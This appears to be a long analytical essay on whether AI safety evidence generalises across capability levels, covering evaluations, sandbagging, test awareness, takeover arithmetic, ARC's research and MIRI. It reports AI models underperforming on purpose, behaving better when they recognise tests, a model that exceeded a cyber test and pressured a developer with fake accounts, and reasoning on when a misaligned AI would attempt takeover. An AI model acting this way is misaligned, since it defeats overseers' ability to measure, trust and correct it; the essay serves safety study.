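| The correct rule could be anything | 1 million | None |

The last row is the no-free-lunch theorem again. If the developers assume nothing about the correct rule, the AI can't know what to do in any new situation, so it can be sure of avoiding mistakes only if it always asks before acting. It becomes useful only when the developers assume something about the rule, for example that it is on a list of candidates. If the correct rule isn't on the list, the remaining candidates may all agree on a catastrophic action, and the AI will then take it without asking.

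Shah thought developers should avoid ambitious targets such as human values or the best behaviour in every situation, because these are so complicated that even people would get them wrong. A modest target is easier to get right but may still require a lot of human work. Nayebi's corrigible AI, for example, does nothing until somebody approves. If each approval took ten seconds, approving a million actions a day would require about 350 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and they would have to understand what they were approving.

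## Whether evidence from one level of capability holds at the next

Without a guarantee that covers every level, developers have to know which level their system has reached. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Shah expected developers to catch any serious fault in a system five times as intelligent as a person. Demski replied that tools suited to such a system help only if developers can be confident that it is no more intelligent than that. If it is more intelligent, earlier versions of the system, which Shah had counted on to help, may no longer understand what the new one is doing.

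Demski had pointed to GPT-3 as a model that was more capable than it seemed. He presumed this was why the researcher Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the model could give better medical advice than any doctor if someone could draw out its knowledge.

Even if developers know the level of capability, they still need evidence that they can trust their tools at that level. Experiments could provide that evidence, but Demski pointed out that developers can safely experiment on such a system only after they have solved its safety problem in some other way.

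Shah replied by proposing that the range over which a technique works be stated as growth in computing power, network size or data, which are easier to measure than intelligence. Developers would still have to find out how large that range is, probably by looking at how much growth earlier techniques kept working through before they failed.

### Scores depend on the tester

Computing power is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, such as better instructions, access to tools and a little extra training. Most of these methods raised scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Anthropic's original buffer between tests was a sixfold increase in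 compute, so one such method discovered after the tests could use up most of it.

Testers also tend to stop sooner than users do. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting, complains of tests that run at a fraction of the computing power models get in real use. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $s$ on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

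$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

If the chance of success per attempt, $s$, is 1%, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 5%, so a tester who stops after five will probably conclude that the model can't do the task. A criminal who wants to break into a computer can let the model try 500 times, and has about a 99% chance of succeeding.

A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. In December 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave models an arithmetic test and let them read that scoring above 50% would lead their developers to remove their arithmetic skill. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when a high score had no such penalty.

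Extra training can often recover an ability that a model is hiding. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only if the request contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A few good demonstrations were often enough. When they had no demonstrations but could score the answers, reinforcement learning often worked too. But these models weren't trying to resist the training, and both methods need someone who can do the task or recognise a good answer. The Seoul summary mentions tests on which models already outperform the experts who grade them.

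### Limits that nobody could rule out

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievability used Chernobyl to describe how a safety limit can fail when operators can't see how close they are to it. The operators had strict instructions to keep the reactor away from the conditions in which it later exploded. To follow them, they needed a figure called the reactivity margin, but the control system didn't display it, and a computer in a separate building had to calculate it.

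AI developers have had similar trouble. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them to prevent misuse for weapons. Treating an uncertain reading as a high one is sensible. A developer gives up fairly little when this only means adding safeguards, but would give up much more if passing the threshold meant stopping.

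In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, though it sometimes misread complicated instructions. METR said it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked like a normal step along the existing trend.

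For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It had access for ten working days and ran only a few tests of its own. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them.

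Trends are a reasonable substitute when no adequate tests are left, but using them weakens the case for renewed assurances. Estimating a new model's capability from a trend requires assuming that the latest step was like the earlier ones. This method would be the least likely to reveal a model far above the trend.

### When a model recognises a test

Researchers also need to know what a model tends to do, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to identify which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

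*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI, reports that training OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against acting covertly cut its rate of covert actions in 26 kinds of test from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied how much the models suspected this, those that suspected a test acted covertly less often. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

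The same question arose after a 2026 test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

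Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated them, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about why. Better training may have improved the models, or the models may have detected that they were being tested.

Let $b$ be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and let $a$ be the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in a test it recognises, testers will see it misbehave at a rate of

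$$(1 - a)\,b$$

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs. Suppose a successor misbehaves in 5%. If neither model recognises any tests, $b$ has fallen to 5%, and users will see about a quarter as much misbehaviour. But if $b$ is still 21% and the successor recognises 76% of the tests, testers will measure the same 5% while users see no improvement.

Small samples make this harder. A model that misbehaves in 7% of runs has about a 4% chance of showing no misbehavior in 43 runs. To be similarly confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without misbehavior, and the model must not be able to tell those runs from real use.

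Developers are trying to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats models' awareness of being tested as an issue for its fixed tests, and describes monitoring models during training and internal use and simulating their release. Tests that use records of real work should be harder for models to recognise. But *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out that these records come from the past, which differs systematically from the future, so models will probably learn to spot these tests too.

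### The try that nobody can practise

Even if we could read today's model perfectly, we would not know whether the next one will be safe. In *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that people can experiment only on AIs that won't kill everyone if the experiment fails. They must then apply what they learned to an AI that could kill everyone, and if they are wrong, they can't try again. He writes that lending someone ten dollars won't show whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing.

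Arithmetic makes the worry more precise. Suppose that, compared with continuing to behave well, an AI would gain $G$ from a successful takeover and lose $K$ from a failed one. If its chance of success is $p$, an attempt is worthwhile only when $pG > (1-p)K$, or

$$p > \frac{K}{G + K}$$

Suppose an AI wants to take over and judges its chances well. If it would lose three times as much from a failed attempt as it would gain from a successful one, it waits until its chance of success exceeds 75%. Its abilities could improve smoothly, raising that chance from 1% to 74%, and developers would see only good behaviour. The first attempt they saw would probably succeed. However, developers may never build such an AI.

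Yudkowsky takes his examples of failure from space and war. In 1993, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had most likely leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but they can't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on Earth.

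His other NASA example applies more directly to Shah's plan to notice problems and fix them. In 1982, engineers radioed new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to help its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive another update to correct the mistake.

Yudkowsky's critics had already argued that people can learn a great deal before the critical try. Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach researchers a lot about alignment. Carlsmith thought people might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from the failure. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that earlier AIs are informative. NASA would have done worse without what it learned from its previous probes, but it still lost the Mars Observer.

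In a comment on the essay, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, restated the critics' view. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work with weaker AIs can lower that chance substantially. How much this work helps depends on the time available, how well people use it, and how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. He complained that Yudkowsky rarely engages with the best reasons for expecting such work to help. Another reader thought the dispute was over how much of what people learn from weaker AIs applies to stronger ones, and that the essay's arguments couldn't settle it.

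One reader in the thread also summarised an earlier objection by Buck Shlegeris, who thinks the first AI able to take over might not differ from its predecessors in the ways that matter. The reader contrasted this with views like Yudkowsky's, on which a single important difference is probably fatal. The reader thought Shlegeris must expect either that each difference is much less likely to matter or that safety can survive more of them.

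Suppose the new AI differs from its predecessors in ten ways, each with the same independent chance of breaking a safeguard. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under the two assumptions about how many broken safeguards it takes:

| Chance that each difference breaks a safeguard | One break is fatal | Three breaks are fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 30% | 97% | 62% |

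Two people who agree that the new AI will differ in ten ways could therefore put the risk at 0.1% or 97%. Developers can reduce the number of differences by testing each safeguard on AIs as similar as possible to the new one. They can move from the second column towards the third by using safeguards that fail for different reasons. But if an AI is trying to get past the safeguards, the breaks won't be independent, because it can target several at once.

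Another objection is that an AI attempting a takeover may also get only one try and can't practise on the real world. If it overestimates its chances, it might try too early, fail, and give people the warning that Carlsmith hopes for. Another reader doubted that people would respond to such a warning by putting any lasting protection in place.

### If each system differs little from the last

The argument from gradual progress is that no step has to be very large. If each AI is only slightly more capable than the last, safeguards need to be extended only a little each time, and problems should first appear in a weak and clumsy form. People would also have AIs almost as capable as the newest one to help them check it. Superintelligence would then arrive under very different conditions than if somebody built it tomorrow.

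Some evidence supports this. When *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* appeared in 2025, training had already produced misaligned models by accident, but they had been easy to detect and often wrote their bad intentions in their visible reasoning. The essay's author had also become less worried that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned AI. He put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in 2024.

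But he gives a reason problems might stop being easy to detect. A language model can play many characters, including a crude AI villain from fiction and a realistic superintelligence. A weak model plays the superintelligence badly, so training for good results favours the simpler characters. As the model improves, training increasingly favours characters that behave as a real superintelligence might, and a misaligned character of that kind would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

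He worried most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because it could reward an AI for acquiring money and power. He put the chance of catastrophe from this danger at 20–25%. He thought people had hardly encountered it yet, because developers had done little of this training. Good behaviour before a new kind of training is weak evidence about behaviour after it, even if the two models are close in capability.

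In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani gives about a 90% chance that today's AIs try to do roughly what people intend in the vast majority of cases. If they do, he gives an 80% chance that this will stay true into early superintelligence, so the chance that both hold is about 72%. He still thinks the rare exceptions would leave the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the first claim is also true of human slaves. This is a good question, because slaves may obey almost all the time while they have no chance to escape.

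Gradual progress in capability also doesn't guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. METR found Mythos 5 roughly on trend in capability, yet it was the most aggressive model that either Anthropic or AISI tested after the incident. The rate of cheating on one programming benchmark rose sharply and then fell to zero over three OpenAI models. Anyone who had used one model's rate to predict the next model's would have been badly wrong both times.

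The two views predict different things:

| What to observe | Gradual change | A critical step unlike the others |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to escape control | Clumsy attempts by weaker AIs come first | Few or none until an AI expects to succeed |
| Safeguards tested on the previous model | Work slightly less well on the next | Keep working, then several fail together |
| Forecasts of the next model's behaviour | Usually close | Close until the critical step, then badly wrong |

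Both views predict that an AI with no chance of taking over will usually behave well, so such behaviour does little to show which view is right. Developers could test the third row with little effort by publishing forecasts of each model's behaviour before they train it. Frequent surprises would count against the gradual view. A long run of accurate forecasts would be weaker evidence for it, because on Yudkowsky's view the forecasts fail only when it is too late.

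### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

Both problems arose when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

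METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing it. Some examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers severe, unknown misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely", partly because of its experience with previous models. If that judgement is wrong, the company claims only that its other measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

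METR's doubt about the methods limits what anyone can learn from a "low" rating. Suppose someone thinks, before seeing the report, that there is a 10% chance the risk is high, and suppose the methods always give "low" when the risk is low. A "low" rating would then reduce that chance to about 1% if the methods detect a high risk 90% of the time, but only to about 8% if they detect it 20% of the time.

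The review also has an awkward implication for the next renewal. An argument from limited capability gets weaker with every better model, so Anthropic will have to rely more on its safeguards and alignment training. Let $c$ be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe if it tries, $m$ the chance that it is misaligned enough to try, and $f$ the chance that the safeguards then fail. The risk is

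$$c\,m\,f$$

With invented values of 2%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model raises $c$ from 2% to 40% and nothing else changes, the risk is 2%. To bring it back to 0.1%, Anthropic would have to cut $m \times f$ to a twentieth of its value and show that it had done so. Meanwhile, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

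Earlier renewals had already become less reassuring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's risk rating for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, and the company argued that this rating also covered future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's February 2026 report still rated misalignment risk "very low", but in May METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. By August, Anthropic's rating had risen to "low". The August report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse, which the company hadn't noticed earlier.

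The next reviewers, a team from METR, should at least be able to examine evidence for themselves instead of relying on one report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the team began to receive access similar to an employee's in October. The public may still not learn much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

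More access also won't make up for a lack of methods. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on those tests.

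Anthropic could test its detection methods by deliberately making some copies of a model misaligned, then asking a team that hasn't been told which copies they are to find them with its usual methods. The share the team found would estimate the detection rate in the example above, though deliberately created misalignment may be easier to find than misalignment that arises naturally. Anthropic already draws on experience with training designed to produce misalignment, but claims only that this experience makes severe, unknown misalignment "somewhat unlikely".

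## Whether aiming at the worst case holds up useful work

Some researchers look for a technique that would work even in the worst case, because there is no settled way to show that the next AI is safe. Critics say this holds up useful work. Whether they are right depends on how people use the worst-case standard.

Developers could release nothing until they have an alignment technique that works at every level of capability. No known technique for a useful AI meets this standard, so the rule would stop nearly all releases. But none of the large developers has adopted it, so it hasn't delayed anything yet.

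Researchers can also use the standard to choose what to work on while developers keep using weaker techniques. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. Most messages have no eavesdropper, but a method that works against one also works without one, and people could keep sending messages while the inventors worked. Used this way, the standard can delay other work only by drawing away people, money and attention.

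### Christiano's method

*My research methodology* describes how Christiano uses the worst case. He proposes a way to train an AI, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the AI ends up egregiously misaligned. If he can, he repairs or replaces the proposal. He also rejects a proposal if the resulting AI couldn't compete with unsafe ones. If he finds no story, he fills in more of the proposal's details, which makes flaws easier to spot.

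The goal is fairly modest. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he defined alignment as an AI trying to do what you want it to do. Such an AI could still make mistakes.

His example starts with human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI looks for plans whose videos would get high ratings. But the AI may come to understand the world better than the raters. It could then find a plan to take control of the cameras without any rater noticing and show people a fiction that looks better than any real future. Christiano wasn't certain this would happen, but the story was plausible, so he looked for a better approach.

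The next proposal, iterated amplification, gives the raters AI assistants to point out consequences they missed. It fails if the AI learns things that the assistants can't find out. For example, an AI that has studied a huge number of videos might be able to predict what code is running on a computer that no camera can see. The search that produced this knowledge may be too complicated for the assistants to repeat or divide among themselves, in which case they couldn't warn the raters that the hidden code will take over the cameras. People could refuse to use the AI's knowledge, but they would lose to competitors who used it.

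Imitative generalization is meant to avoid this by searching only for descriptions of the world that people can understand, perhaps with help. People would use the description to predict the videos and see whether anyone was tampering with the cameras. In Christiano's failure story, the search finds a description written entirely in terms of atoms. It predicts the videos, but nobody can find a burglar in it. Adding a translation into familiar concepts makes the description longer without improving its predictions. If each extra bit halves a description's prior probability, a 1,000-bit translation multiplies that probability by $2^{-1000}$, so the search leaves the translation out.

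Christiano then found a contradiction in his story. The computer is part of the world, so it can't simulate the world, including itself, in atomic detail. But the AI could still use some simpler set of concepts that was just as foreign to people. He thought this version could happen, and went back to improving the proposal.

### Why the harder problem might be quicker

Christiano gives three reasons why aiming at the worst case might save time. Thinking of one way a technique could fail is often much faster than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also work with simple or extreme examples, because the technique has to handle those too. Finally, they don't need to predict what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

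The first reason is sound but incomplete, because people can take much longer to recognise that a failure matters than to describe it. In the comments, Shah recalled that people had already objected to amplification in about 2016, because assistants who each knew only one language would struggle to translate between two. He thought Christiano's later objection was mostly a clearer version of this one. Christiano replied that he had probably always had some story of how amplification could fail, but that until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes.

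Shah nevertheless strongly supported the method, so a person can reject the standard as a requirement and still value it as a way to do research.

Christiano estimated that the search had a 25–50% chance of success, but he expected even a failed search to identify simple situations in which misalignment seemed inevitable. He counted a good explanation of why alignment is impossible as a second kind of success. In his experience, people can surprisingly often either solve a theoretical problem or learn clearly why they can't.

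He didn't want applied researchers to wait. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter. Even a method that was very good in theory would need code, data and experiments, which he expected to take orders of magnitude more resources than the theory. He had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going.

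### From latent knowledge to random networks

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, in 2021. That December, ARC published a report on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a problem that amplification had failed to solve. ELK means getting an AI to tell people what it knows when its ordinary outputs don't reveal it.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains ELK using the example of an AI that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the AI may predict footage in which everything looks fine, even though it has worked out that the footage is false. Developers could train it to answer questions about the bank, but it might learn to say what a person watching the footage would believe. Those answers match the truth whenever people can check them, so training doesn't distinguish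 this AI from one that has learned to report the truth.

The visitor thought ELK made sense philosophically but had trouble thinking of experiments to run on current models. ARC hasn't solved ELK, and has since moved to the narrower question of whether researchers can estimate how often a network will do something by analysing its weights, without running it on examples.

The answer matters for safety because a dangerous action may be too rare to turn up in tests. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple scheme in which developers build a detector for catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that trigger it, and train the model to avoid those outputs. If developers could calculate the probability of a catastrophic output from the model's weights, they could train the model to reduce it without ever having seen such an output. According to a summary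 of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team first tried to estimate rare events in more realistic models, then turned to simpler networks with random weights.

ARC's main published result is in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every neuron feeds all the neurons in the next layer.) Researchers usually estimate such a network's average output by running it on many random inputs. ARC's method instead describes the distribution of the inputs with numbers called cumulants and calculates how each layer changes them. The first cumulants are averages, the second measure how much the neurons vary, separately and together, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a bell curve.

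Suppose the network has $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons, and the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most

$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K$$

where $c_K$ depends only on $K$. A wider network is therefore easier to analyse and a deeper one harder. With $K = 4$, going from two layers to eight multiplies this limit by $4^4 = 256$. They did prove that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, the method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling, apart from constant factors.

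In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10–100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The result for rare events is more relevant to safety. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Running those samples instead would leave a 99% chance of never seeing the event.

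This is progress on the problem ARC chose, but that problem is still a long way from aligning an AI. The method's guarantees apply to random networks, and training gives a network structure that the method doesn't account for. When Wu and colleagues used it to train a very small network to imitate another, it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. ARC has made some progress on trained networks with two layers. It also ran a public contest with $100,000 in prizes to find better methods for deeper random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final round used networks with 16 layers and closed on October 17, 2026.

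### What ARC's researchers say about their chances

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) openly acknowledge that much of their plan is still missing. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from June 2026, describes the plan. ARC would watch a model during training, record each new structure as it forms, use those records to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was small enough.

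Worst-case thinking is the reason for watching a model's training. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except what the program does. If a model's weights were like that, nobody could check the model by reading them after training.

But ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into a better estimate, and the researcher says that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world data or on deciding what a model should be aligned to. Work on detecting when a model gives good-looking answers for the wrong reasons, which might have solved ELK, is mostly paused because nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise conjecture.

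In 2026 Christiano returned to lead ARC after working on AI safety for the US government. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He is fairly sure that good explanations of neural networks exist, but he thinks finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network. ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, including a set of tiny ones, one of which has 432 parameters.

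Christiano's estimates of 25–50% and 10% are for different things, so the drop doesn't show that he lost confidence in the approach. In 2021 he was estimating the chance of finding a method that looked sound on paper. The newer goal has a deadline and requires methods that work automatically on trained models and real data.

A project with a 10% chance of success can be worth pursuing. Ten independent projects with those odds would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

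He now describes ARC as a backup plan. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and that researchers would then have only months or years to find something else, in very chaotic conditions. This is a good reason to do some of the thinking early, and doing so doesn't require anyone to stop using existing methods.

### MIRI's move to policy

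MIRI did mainly theoretical research for many years. In 2016 its researchers published *Logical Induction*, which describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They showed that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against these probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The guarantee is impressive, but the method is far too slow to use. A MIRI researcher also proposed the quantilizer.

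In 2020 MIRI wound down a largely unpublished research programme begun in 2017, because progress had been disappointing. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, since it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In its 2025 statement, MIRI still gave lack of time as a reason, saying that it was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two and that it thought governments had been slow to respond.

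A critic could say that MIRI's standard was so strict that MIRI rejected its own work. MIRI says the problem is very hard and time is short. Both explanations predict MIRI's record of some good theorems and no technique that developers can use on today's models.

### What applied work has delivered

Applied researchers have achieved much more. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. By 2022 OpenAI had used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model whose answers people preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The same approach helped make ChatGPT possible.

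This success counts against the claim that worst-case thinking stalls useful work. Christiano helped invent training from human feedback, even though it is the first proposal his method rules out. By 2016 he was already thinking about amplification, which is supposed to help when people can't judge an AI's work on their own. Someone who required a technique to hold up in the worst case before deploying it would have rejected human feedback, but Christiano developed it while looking for a technique that would keep working for longer.

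Recent applied work is also moving quickly. In a 2026 study, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. Their best method against deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and it kept working in unfamiliar tests and on a model 4.5 times as large. In Shah's terms, the method works across at least two-thirds of an order of magnitude, which is useful for the next model but much less than a guarantee at every level.

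Interpretability has become useful too. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test and found that it sometimes behaved worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had set out to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had switched to more immediate problems and to measuring its progress by experiment.

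People disagree about what all this has achieved. In November 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but expressed great worry about future ones. Less than a year later, Christiano wrote that modern AI systems are not aligned with what people intend. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. A reader of Christiano's post thought recent hacking incidents occurred at similar rates in all models, although their developers had invested very different amounts in alignment.

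Some of this applied work borrows from worst-case thinking. Anthropic's list includes a benchmark of records designed to evade AI monitors, and a way of testing defences against an AI that deliberately does poor alignment research. In both, the researchers assume the worst about what the AI is trying to do, but not about how capable it is. Debate, which started with a theorem about arbitrarily capable liars, is now part of a proposed safety case for real systems. Other work, such as the backflip experiment, needed no worst-case assumption.

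### Can the record show that anyone was held up?

The records of ARC and MIRI show that research aimed at the worst case has produced little that developers can use. To show that it delayed useful work, critics would also need to know what the researchers would have done otherwise.

*Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that ARC's line of work has between one and ten full-time staff. If 500 people worked on AI safety and ten of them did this, moving all ten to applied work would increase the number of people doing other safety work by about 2%. The loss to that work could be larger if the ten were unusually good, or if their criticism discouraged others from developing imperfect techniques, but nobody has measured either effect.

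There is also no control group. Applied researchers at AI companies have had more staff, more computing power and products that made money from their results. They chose problems where they could expect progress within months, while ARC chose one that might be impossible to solve. Even if both groups had worked equally well, the applied researchers would have produced more results by now.

ARC's change of goal is the closest thing to a test. Neyman and colleagues reported that 2025 brought the fastest progress one of them had seen since 2022, and credited most of it to a more specific goal, beating sampling. ARC still wanted methods that would work in the worst case, so vagueness may have slowed it more than strictness did. DeepMind's interpretability team also moved to goals it could measure. But ARC was judging its own progress, and a team might well feel that it is moving faster after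 choosing an easier problem.

Christiano makes a better argument for moving people to applied work. He thinks existing methods can probably scale to broadly superhuman AI in principle, but that developers may still lose control because they don't apply those methods well enough. Applying them better could then reduce the risk a lot, and he calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He also thinks most alignment work should aim at a scientific understanding of how models behave, with a smaller effort on fundamentally new methods.

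Christiano still doesn't think any existing method is good enough to rely on alone. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives none of them better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months, and they could then move to other work.
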